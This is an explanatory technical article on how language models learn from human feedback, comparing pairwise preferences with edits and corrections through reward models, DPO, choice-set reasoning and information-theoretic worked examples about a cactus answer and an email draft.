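# What edits reveal about human intent compared with pairwise preferences

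## Comparisons, edits and how a model learns from them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is first trained on huge amounts of existing text, which enables it to continue almost any passage but does little to make it answer a request the way the person asking would like. Developers narrow that gap by collecting human feedback on the model's answers and training the model further on it. Most of this feedback consists of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. People also give feedback by editing an answer into something they like more. Anyone who tidies up a machine-written email before sending it does this without thinking of it as feedback. Comparisons and edits are both evidence of what people want from a model, but they tend to come from different people, working for different reasons,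 and developers train on them in different ways.

### One draft and four responses

Suppose someone asks a model how to look after a cactus and gets this ten-word answer:

> Water your cactus every day and keep it in shade.

This is a draft, meaning the model's output before a person changes it. Both parts of its advice are bad, since daily watering rots the roots and most cacti need sun. A person who sees the draft can respond in at least four ways.

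A person can also compare the model's answer with another one. A comparison, or pairwise preference, is a judgment that one of two given answers is better. Suppose the second answer is "Cacti are hardy plants that suit beginners". A sensible judge would probably prefer it because, although useless, it wouldn't kill any plants, unlike the first. The record would show only which answer the judge preferred. The people who make such judgments are mostly paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models from OpenAI, and asked to infer what the writer of each request had intended. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the annotators were guessing at other people's wishes, and the paper acknowledges that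 they could guess wrong.

In error marking, people point out the wrong words in a draft without replacing them, for example by underlining "day" and "shade". *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports the first user study of how much effort this takes and how well a translation system learns from it. Ten annotators, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on German machine translations of TED talks. Marking gave them no way to show that a word was missing or that a phrase was in the wrong place.

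A person can correct a draft to read, "Water your cactus every fortnight and keep it in sunlight." An edit is any change a person makes to a draft, together with the changed text, and a correction is an edit that repairs what the editor takes to be an error. Professional translators produce many corrections because much of their work now consists of repairing machine translations. The repaired translation is called a post-edit. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe the typical case for ordinary users, who fix a writing assistant's draft because they need the text for their own purposes. Nobody has to ask for the feedback or pay for it. But GPT-4 played the user in their experiments, so their view that a hidden, describable preference drives real people's edits remains a conjecture.

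Or they can rewrite it: "Let the soil dry out completely between waterings, and find the plant your sunniest windowsill." A rewrite is an edit that replaces most of the draft. Both paid annotators and ordinary users write them, and there is no sharp boundary between a rewrite and a heavy correction. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses chains of small revisions, each addressing one criticised passage, and treats the last version as a full rewrite of the first. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, groups local edits with rewrites because both give the model an improved text to learn from, whereas a comparison gives it only an order.

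### From comparisons to a trained model

To train on comparisons, researchers usually start by assuming that every answer has a reward, a number that stands for how much a person values it, and that people pick the answer with the higher reward more reliably as the gap widens. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes this exact. For a request $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$,

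$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of four points gives it 98%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) liken the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

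The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to the same request changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot show whether either answer was any good. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this was true of human judges, so they assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the case. Human judges do disagree, and the contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

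Nobody observes rewards directly. A reward model is a neural network that estimates them, taking in a request and an answer and returning a single number. Developers adjust the network to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the network scores the cactus draft one point above its rival but the annotator chose the rival, the loss is 1.31. If the network had instead scored the rival one point higher, the loss would be 0.31.

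Once the reward model is good enough, reinforcement learning uses its scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also penalizes drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of requests. Their annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations and then on these comparisons, to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than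 a hundred times larger.

RLHF is awkward to run, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the reinforcement learning problem, penalty included, has a known solution. The ideal model $\pi^*$ is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the probability of each answer multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

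$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But it is the same for both answers to a request, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the fixed starting model. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss for one comparison is then

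$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model with this loss. It takes the change in each answer's log probability since training began, and pushes up the difference between the preferred answer's change and the rejected answer's. Before training, neither probability has changed and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's lowers the loss to 0.63. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

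The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. This matters for edits because DPO teaches a model to favour one text over another without necessarily teaching it to write the favoured one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a target text by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. With an edit, the edited text is the target and the draft is not used.

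Error markings allow something in between. Kreutzer and colleagues gave each token in the draft a positive weight if the annotator had left it alone and a negative weight, such as −0.5, if the annotator had marked it.

An edit can also be treated as a comparison in which the edited text wins and the draft loses. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in translation. An annotator making a comparison judges two existing texts, whereas a post-editor writes the second text with the aim of improving on the first. They consider the resulting preference reliable "by construction", but this holds only to the extent that editors improve the text. Several teams have since adapted the DPO loss to such pairs.

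### Counting the changes

The simplest measure of how much a person changed a text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The cactus correction replaces "day" with "fortnight" and "shade" with "sunlight" and keeps the other eight words, so its edit distance, counted in words, is 2.

Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits divided by the length of the reference, the text the draft is measured against. The corrected sentence has ten words and took two edits, so the TER is 2/10, or 20%. If the editor had also inserted "bright" before "sunlight", it would be 3/11, or 27%. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), which sets out the measure, also counts moving a run of words as one edit. If the editor's only change were to move "every day" to the front,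 the TER would be 10%, ignoring capitalization. Plain edit distance counts that move as four edits, two deletions and two insertions.

TER depends heavily on the choice of reference. Snover and colleagues scored two systems' translations of 100 Arabic sentences. Against the closest of four independently written translations, the average TER was 49.6%. When annotators edited the machine output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, the rate fell to 33.5%. The researchers had coached them to change as little as possible, so this is close to a minimum. The amount of editing in ordinary post-edits varies widely. In the two test sets that Berger and colleagues used, the machine drafts had a TER of about 36% for German translations of Wikipedia text and 17% for Russian translations of Microsoft software text. In the Russian training data, post-editors had left more than half of the sentences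 untouched.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing "shade" with "sunlight" reverses the advice, but it counts the same as replacing "your" with "the". Gao and colleagues use edit distance, counted in tokens, to estimate the user's effort. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a single word can take ten seconds or ten minutes to get right.

### Where the two kinds of feedback come from

Edits have a longer history than pairwise preferences, mostly in translation. According to Hutchins (1997), Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed using human editors before and after the machine around 1950, when hardly anyone had written about machine translation. By the end of that decade, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were using human translation work to improve their system. In *Research Methodology for Machine Translation*,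 Edmundson and Hays (1958) describe a cycle in which they collected data from careful translations of Russian scientific text, analysed them and revised the program. *Studies in machine translation-8* (1959), by Harper, Hays and Scott, instructed RAND's post-editors to record preferred English equivalents and the grammatical connections between words, as well as correcting the text. Hays (1960) reports that the group reached this policy "after some trial and error", which suggests that the changed text alone did not give them enough information.

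Translation kept producing edits because clients need text that is fit for use, so translators correct machine drafts and sell the result. This creates pairs of draft and final text as a by-product, although Berger and colleagues point out that the draft is usually discarded. Post-editing has outlasted several generations of technology. In a survey covered in Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, between 90 and 98 percent of respondents who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing.

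Comparisons came to machine learning later. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe how people gave a learning program advice in a programming language in the 1990s, then numerical rewards in the 2000s, and then comparisons, which people found easier to give and researchers found harder to use. Christiano and colleagues made comparisons practical on a larger scale. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Much of the appeal was that a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a many-jointed robot through one. This also holds to some extent for text, where Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

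Comparisons were also easy to standardise, and they fitted a loss function that researchers already had. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe that many people now treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences, and they consider pairwise comparison a very limited way for a person to communicate. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* found in August 2026 that most large-scale training pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two answers.

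A comparison is easy to interpret because it records which of two texts a person chose. It is harder to tell what a person wanted from an edit, because nobody recorded the alternatives. Someone who replaced "day" with "fortnight" objected to "day", but might have been just as happy with "month". They may have approved of the eight words they kept, or they may have stopped editing once the plant was safe. Edits also depend on the instructions. A translator whose client wants only the gist will leave clumsy sentences that the same translator would fix for publication.

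## Reading an edit as a choice among alternatives

To learn from an edit, a developer has to assume what the alternatives were. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a general method based on this kind of assumption, originally for robots that learn from people. The method treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set, and assumes that people tend to choose options with a higher reward. Comparing two outputs, correcting one and switching the robot off are then the same sort of evidence, and differ mainly in what else the person could have done. Metz and colleagues later extended this approach in their classification of feedback.

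### Known options and implied ones

For a reward function $r$ and a choice set $C$, the method gives the probability that a person chooses option $c$ as

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, measures how reliably people choose what they value. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that, if a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, this form adds the fewest further assumptions about that person.

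A comparison has two options, and both are on record:

$$P(A \mid r, \{A,B\}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the gap between the rewards multiplied by $\beta$. For a correction, let $d$ be the draft, $e$ the edited text, and $C(d)$ all the texts that the person could have turned the draft into, including the draft itself. Then

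$$P(e \mid r, C(d)) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(e))}{\sum_{e' \in C(d)} \exp(\beta\, r(e'))}.$$

The denominator now has a term for every change the person could have made, and nobody has a list of those changes. Jeon and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the person searches through far more options than anyone could show them, and a risk, because a developer who is wrong about the options will draw the wrong conclusions.

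In their version of the formula, the options are all the nudges someone could give a robot arm at one moment. A nudge is not a complete movement, so they convert each one into the path that stays closest to the original while passing through the new position. This step is mostly unnecessary for text because an edited text is already a complete output.

The paper illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a small grid, past a rug, towards a goal. The reward has three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If people always choose the best option, each choice rules out any weights that would have made another option better. In the comparison, the person picks the path that avoids the rug, which eliminates the half of the possibilities in which going on the rug is good. A correction eliminates more, because the person could have chosen a nudge that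 left the robot grazing the rug, and didn't. Neither the comparison nor the correction reveals anything about the weight on reaching the goal, because every available path ends there. A demonstration, in which the person shows the robot a whole path, does reveal something about that weight, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

The same limit applies to text. Any small correction to the cactus draft still leaves a sentence about water and light, so it can't show whether the reader would have preferred a diagram.

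### Three readings of one edit

The formula does not specify which texts belong in $C(d)$. The strongest assumption is that $C(d)$ contains every text the person could have written, so the edited text is the best possible one and the edit is equivalent to a demonstration. SFT on edited text fits this assumption, since it trains the model to reproduce the text as if nothing better existed. The assumption may be reasonable when an expert with plenty of time has rewritten a draft, but it fails when someone fixes only the worst fault. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users may improve a draft only partly, leaving it far from ideal, and that a model trained to imitate the result can then behave worse than it should.

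A more modest reading is that the person considered the changes they had the time and skill to make to the draft, and chose the best combination. Jeon and colleagues interpret corrections this way. On this reading, the words that the person kept are informative too, because the person could have changed them. The reading fails when the developer misjudges which changes were available to the person, for instance by assuming that a user who fixed one line had read the whole page.

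The weakest reading of an edit is that the edited text is better than the draft. Jeon and colleagues put this in a separate category, "improvement", where the choice set contains only the two texts and the formula for comparisons applies. Berger and colleagues treat post-edits in much the same way. The reading still holds for half-finished edits, which worried Misra and colleagues, who use it to train models with DPO. They derive the Bradley-Terry form from an assumption about how much more often users would edit one text into another than the reverse. The reading fails if the edit made the text worse. Even when the edit is an improvement, the reading ignores every change the person could have made but didn't.

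Jeon and colleagues took the category from *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), in which users give a robot a better trajectory that need not be the best one. The underlying theory is older. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, imagine a user who searches only a subset of the possible results, chosen by the user, and returns something better than what the system offered. One of their examples is a reader correcting a machine-translated wiki page. They measure the quality of the feedback with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, such that

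$$U(e) - U(d) \;\geq\; \alpha\,\big(U(y^*) - U(d)\big),$$

where $U$ is the value to the user and $y^*$ is the best possible result. If the draft is worth 2, the best text 12 and the edited text 4, the edit has closed a fifth of the gap and $\alpha$ can be at most 0.2.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's algorithm describes each result by a list of numerical features and keeps a weight for each feature. After every edit, it adds the features of the edited version to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. They prove that after $T$ rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible result is at most a constant divided by $\alpha\sqrt{T}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the gap between the draft and the best result that each edit closes. The system can therefore approach the best result even if no edit ever produces it. Four times as many edits halve the bound, and halving $\alpha$ doubles it.

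The proof requires more than that each edit be an improvement. Each edit has to close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and the user's values have to be a weighted sum of features that the system already has. The theorem still holds if some edits fall short, but they add a term to the bound that shrinks only if the failures become rarer or smaller. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the basic assumption that an edit improves on the original, using web searches by 16 undergraduates and moving the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks are a rather indirect kind of edit, though, so this result is weak evidence of how often people improve prose when they edit it.

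### The wrong date and the long apology

A small example shows how much the choice of reading matters. A model drafts an email with a wrong date and a long apology. The user can leave it, fix the date, cut the apology or do both. Suppose there are two hypotheses about this user, equally likely at the start. On the accuracy hypothesis the user cares only about getting the date right. On the brevity hypothesis the user also wants the email to be short. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards and their exponentials are:

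| Option | Reward, accuracy only | Exponential | Reward, accuracy and brevity | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fix the date | 2 | 7.39 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Cut the apology | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Do both | 2 | 7.39 | 3 | 20.09 |
| Total | | 16.78 | | 31.19 |

The user does both. As a choice among four options, this has probability $7.39/16.78 = 0.440$ on the accuracy hypothesis and $20.09/31.19 = 0.644$ on the brevity hypothesis. Since the hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the brevity hypothesis a probability of

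$$\frac{0.644}{0.644 + 0.440} = 0.59.$$

If the developer assumes only that the edited email beats the draft, the two probabilities become $7.39/(7.39+1) = 0.881$ and $20.09/(20.09+1) = 0.953$, and the result is

$$\frac{0.953}{0.953 + 0.881} = 0.52.$$

The same edit by the same user moves the estimate by nine points when read as a choice among four alternatives, but by only two when read as "edited beats draft". The second reading lumps the two changes together. Fixing the date is enough to make the edited email much better than the draft under either hypothesis, so the missing apology hardly affects the prediction. The problem is worse with a more reliable user. At $\beta = 3$, the choice among four gives 0.66, while "edited beats draft" gives 0.50, because the edited email is now nearly certain to win under both hypotheses.

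Suppose the user fixes the date and leaves the apology alone. Among four options, this edit has probability 0.440 under the accuracy hypothesis and 0.237 under the brevity hypothesis, so belief in brevity falls to 0.35. Under the merely-better reading, it stays at 0.50, because the draft has the same reward under both hypotheses, and so does the edited email. We can learn from what the user left untouched only if the reading includes more than two options.

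### Corrections to a robot's path

Before language models were common, robotics researchers had already tried to learn from corrections in this way. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm carries a cup and a person pushes it off course. Most earlier controllers would have let the arm give way and then return to its original path, so that the person had to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues interpret the push as a choice of a new path, $\xi_H$, over the robot's own path, $\xi_R$, with

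$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(R(\xi_H;\theta) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of unknown weights in the reward $R$, and the term with $\lambda$ makes large departures from the original path less likely. This is the best-within-reach reading, but the limit on reach is gradual instead of sharp.

The formula requires a sum over every path the person might have wanted, which is impractical while somebody is holding the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate the sum using only the region around the robot's original path. The alternatives disappear, and what remains is

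$$\exp\big(R(\xi_H;\theta) - R(\xi_R;\theta) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2\big).$$

The distance term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the learning as well. Although the derivation starts with every available correction, the resulting rule uses only the original path and the corrected one. It subtracts the features of the original from those of the corrected path and shifts the weights by a multiple of the difference. A longer follow-up, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), notes that this rule matches the algorithm of Shivaswamy and Joachims when the correction alters a single point on the path.

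The email example suggests how inaccurate such a shortcut can be, although the shortcut was designed for smooth movements and not for a menu of four options. For the user who made both changes, it compares $e^3$ with $e^2$ and gives a probability of 0.73 that the user wants brevity, well above the exact 0.59. The shortcut ignores that a user who wants brevity also gains from cutting only the apology, which makes that user less likely to make both changes. It also gets no information from an apology that the user left in.

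The method worked in a test with a robot. Ten participants pushed the robot to correct it when it was about to tilt a cup, carry it too high above a table or move it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from the corrections than when it returned to its original path. They also rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale when it learned, compared with 1.7 when it didn't. But the researchers had chosen the goal, shown each participant the ideal path beforehand and given the robot the two features that mattered. People who edit text have their own goals, and nobody can list every feature that matters to them.

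Even with a short list of features, a correction can change something by accident. Someone pulling a cup down towards the table may also pull it towards themselves. Losey and colleagues simulated a person with this habit. A robot that learned from every changed feature needed correcting at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that learned only from the feature that changed most. The first robot needed more corrections partly because the person had to undo what it had wrongly learned. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically. Edits to text have similar side effects. For example, cutting an apology from an email makes it both shorter and less contrite.

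*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating each push on a robot as an independent event, when several pushes may be parts of one attempt to fix its behaviour. Similarly, an editor who changes "he" to "she" in five places has made one decision, and a system that counts it as five will be too confident about what the editor wants.

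### When the guess about the options is wrong

The user who fixed the date may have been reading on a phone, with the apology below the bottom of the screen. If so, the user could only leave the email as it was or fix the date. Both hypotheses assign the same rewards to those two options, so the edit provides no evidence and belief in brevity should stay at 0.50. A developer who assumes the user had four options would lower it to 0.35. After five such emails in a row, the developer's estimate would fall to 0.04, which means being almost certain that the user didn't mind the apologies, even though the user had never seen them.

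Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) named this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They sorted the errors by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones and by whether the person had access to the best option. They then simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and measured regret, the reward lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. When the best route was among the person's real options, average regret was close to zero. When it wasn't, and the robot assumed all the real options plus some extra ones, average regret was 0.23. When the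 best route was unavailable and the two sets only partly overlapped, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was nearly 25. The median was zero throughout, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did, but a few caused very large losses.

The disasters came from inferring the opposite of what the person wanted. For example, if a company's email templates offer only a long apology and a very long one, an employee who hates apologies will pick the long one. A developer who thinks the options were a short apology and the long one will conclude that the employee likes long apologies.

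Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. For edits, this favours the best-possible reading, which assumes the person could have written anything. But editors routinely fail to consider the best text, and extra options still did harm in a simulation of a similar situation. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That one extra option produced a regret of 0.67. Assuming too many options therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The experiments used simulated demonstrations, so there is no reason to expect the same figures for edited text.

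There is good evidence that people overlook options, even on short menus. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), an economics paper, examines how households choose the deductible on their car collision insurance, which is the part of a claim they pay themselves. In its model, the choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if they chose from a limited set of options. An editor faces far more possibilities than an insurance customer and probably overlooks a larger share of them. The paper treats both the choice sets and the preferences as unknown and works out which combinations of the two fit the data, which is more careful than guessing the choice sets.

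Even a complete list of options can mislead if many are nearly the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right, and 41% of them went left. The exponential formula had predicted 23%, because it counts every variant as a separate option. Possible edits also include many near-duplicates. If the email had three equally good ways to cut the apology and the developer listed each separately, the estimated probability that the user wants brevity, after the user made both edits, would drop from 0.59 to 0.54, though nothing about the user had changed. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to options that resemble many others. For text, this requires measuring similarity in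 meaning, which edit distance does not do.

People also choose whether to edit at all. Someone unhappy with a draft could ask for another, write their own or give up, so correcting it suggests that they thought it worth saving. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and modeled it with a robot that simulated people could either correct or switch off. When every available correction led through lava, switching the robot off was stronger evidence that lava was bad than if no corrections had been possible. Accounting for the meta-choice improved learning when the simulated people chose sensibly between the two kinds of feedback, but made the inferences worse when they chose at random.

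The risk of guessing wrongly is greater for the words an editor kept than for the words they changed. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the user saw the apology, whatever the user thinks of long emails. If the user fixes only the date, the developer's belief that the user prefers brevity falls to 0.46 instead of 0.35, because the user may have missed the apology. If the user also cuts the apology, that belief still rises to 0.59, because the user must have seen the apology to cut it.

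## How much information each judgment carries

An edit carries more information than a pairwise comparison because it has far more possible outcomes than the comparison's two. However, most of the information in an edit concerns how people use language. For any single question about what a person wants, a model can learn as much from a comparison that targets that question as from an edit.

### The one-bit limit

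Information theory measures information by the uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The uncertainty about an outcome $c$ is its entropy,

$$H(c) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c).$$

The outcome of a two-way choice has at most one bit of entropy, which it reaches when both options are equally likely. A comparison cannot remove more uncertainty than its own outcome had, so it can reveal at most one bit about what a person wants. This limit is lower when the outcome is predictable. If a developer was already 98% sure which answer would win, the comparison carries at most 0.14 bits.

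Mistakes reduce the figure further. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that the judge picks the truly better answer 75% of the time. The uncertainty beforehand is one bit. Afterwards, the chosen answer is the better one with probability 0.75, which leaves

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811$$

bits. The judgment has removed 0.19 bits, so a developer needs at least six of them to gather one bit.

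Real annotators may do somewhat better than this. If two annotators work independently and each is right with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors then implies that each is right about 84% of the time, so each comparison carries 0.36 bits. That estimate is probably too high, because annotators who share a bias, such as one toward long answers, will agree without being right.

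### Where the fault is and what should replace it

The cactus draft has ten words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 100,000 ways to replace one word and about 4.5 billion ways to replace two. If all the options were equally likely, these edits would carry about 17 and 32 bits. They carry much less on average because most replacements would make no sense, but some of this information is valuable.

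The most useful part is the location of the fault. There are 45 ways to pick two words out of ten, so if a developer had no idea which two were wrong, learning that they were "day" and "shade" would provide 5.5 bits. To supply as much information, an infallible judge would have to answer at least six yes-or-no questions, and a judge who is right 75% of the time would have to answer about 30. Error marking also supplies the location, but a correction supplies the replacement as well. Metz and colleagues class corrections as instructive feedback because they show both what went wrong and how to put it right.

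A correction shows where the model went wrong only because it can be compared with a draft. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction relative to a specific flawed attempt, whereas a demonstration doesn't depend on an earlier attempt. If the same person had written "Water your cactus every fortnight and keep it in sunlight" from scratch, nobody could tell that the model had gone wrong on watering and light. This advantage shrinks as edits get heavier, and a rewrite that changes nearly every word no longer shows which parts were wrong.

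When a judge compares whole answers, the developer has to work out which difference mattered. A judge who prefers "Cacti are hardy plants that suit beginners" to the draft may have objected to the daily watering or the shade, or may just have liked the friendlier tone. A reward model can learn to separate these explanations, but this takes many comparisons in which they predict different choices. An edit has a milder version of the same problem, since it shows what the person changed but not why.

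### Information about language

The new word "fortnight" would carry 13 bits if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely, but English grammar and a little knowledge of plants rule out nearly all the others, so it carries far fewer. Choosing "fortnight" over "two weeks" hints at where the editor grew up, which is unrelated to how they want a cactus treated.

Mutual information separates the two kinds of content. Let $\theta$ stand for what the person wants and $e$ for the edit. Then

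$$I(\theta; e) = H(e) - H(e \mid \theta),$$

where $H(e \mid \theta)$ is the uncertainty about the edit that would remain for someone who already knew exactly what the person wanted. Habits of phrasing, typing slips and passing moods all contribute to it. Because there are so many ways to word the same wish, the first term is large for almost any edit, but the second is usually nearly as large.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, draws the same distinction between learning from text and learning from scores. It estimates that supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas reinforcement learning supplies roughly one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. An add-on with only 3 million adjustable numbers learned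 as much from those scores as the full 8-billion-parameter model did. This fits the estimate that scores carry little information, but it doesn't show whether the extra information in text is useful.

The self-described speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information in target text is irrelevant to whether an answer succeeds. A model trained on target text has to predict every token, but few of those tokens determine success. A success score carries only one bit, but all of it can be relevant because the score measures nothing else. The essay's best evidence is that models usually improve less from imitating their own successful answers than from reinforcement learning, although imitation provides far more bits per token.

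That evidence applies only partly to edits. Unlike a model's own answers, an edited text contains something new to the model, because a person chose words to replace ones that were wrong. The essay also assumes that the score measures exactly what the developer wants, and a judge who errs a quarter of the time does not provide such a score. Still, a long edited text can contain thousands of bits of information, with only a handful about what the editor wants.

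### What the email edit is worth

The email with the wrong date and the long apology is small enough to work this out in full. The question is again whether the user wants brevity as well as accuracy, with even odds at the start. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should choose which kind of feedback to request by calculating the expected information from each:

$$I(\theta; c) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_c p(c \mid \theta)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid \theta)}{p(c)}.$$

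This is another way of writing mutual information, for any kind of choice $c$. With $\beta = 1$ as before, the user's four options have these probabilities:

| Option | Accuracy only | Accuracy and brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Fix the date | 0.440 | 0.237 | 0.339 |
| Cut the apology | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Do both | 0.440 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.527 | 1.367 | 1.488 |

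The last column gives the developer's forecast before seeing the edit. Knowing which kind of user made the edit would leave an average of $(1.527 + 1.367)/2 = 1.447$ bits of uncertainty about it. The edit therefore carries $1.488 - 1.447 = 0.041$ bits of information about the user's preference on brevity, less than 3% of its entropy. The rest of the entropy comes from the user's unreliability and from the date, which both kinds of user are equally likely to fix.

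Now suppose the developer shows the user the original draft and the fully edited email and asks which is better. As before, the user picks the edited email with probability 0.881 under one hypothesis and 0.953 under the other. These probabilities are so close that the answer provides only 0.013 bits. If the two emails differ only in the apology, the user picks the shorter one with probability 0.500 or 0.731, and the answer provides 0.041 bits. The edit provided the same amount, because the user's decision about the apology is the only part of it that depends on which hypothesis is true.

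The developer had to suspect that apologies mattered to set up that comparison, but not to get the edit. This difference grows when there is more to find out. Suppose the developer also doesn't know whether the user cares about the date, and considers all four combinations of tastes equally likely. The edit now gives 0.129 bits about the date and 0.041 about brevity, or 0.170 in total. Testing the two tastes separately would take two comparisons, one in which only the date differs and another in which only the apology does. A single comparison between the draft and the fully edited email gives 0.124 bits about the two tastes together.

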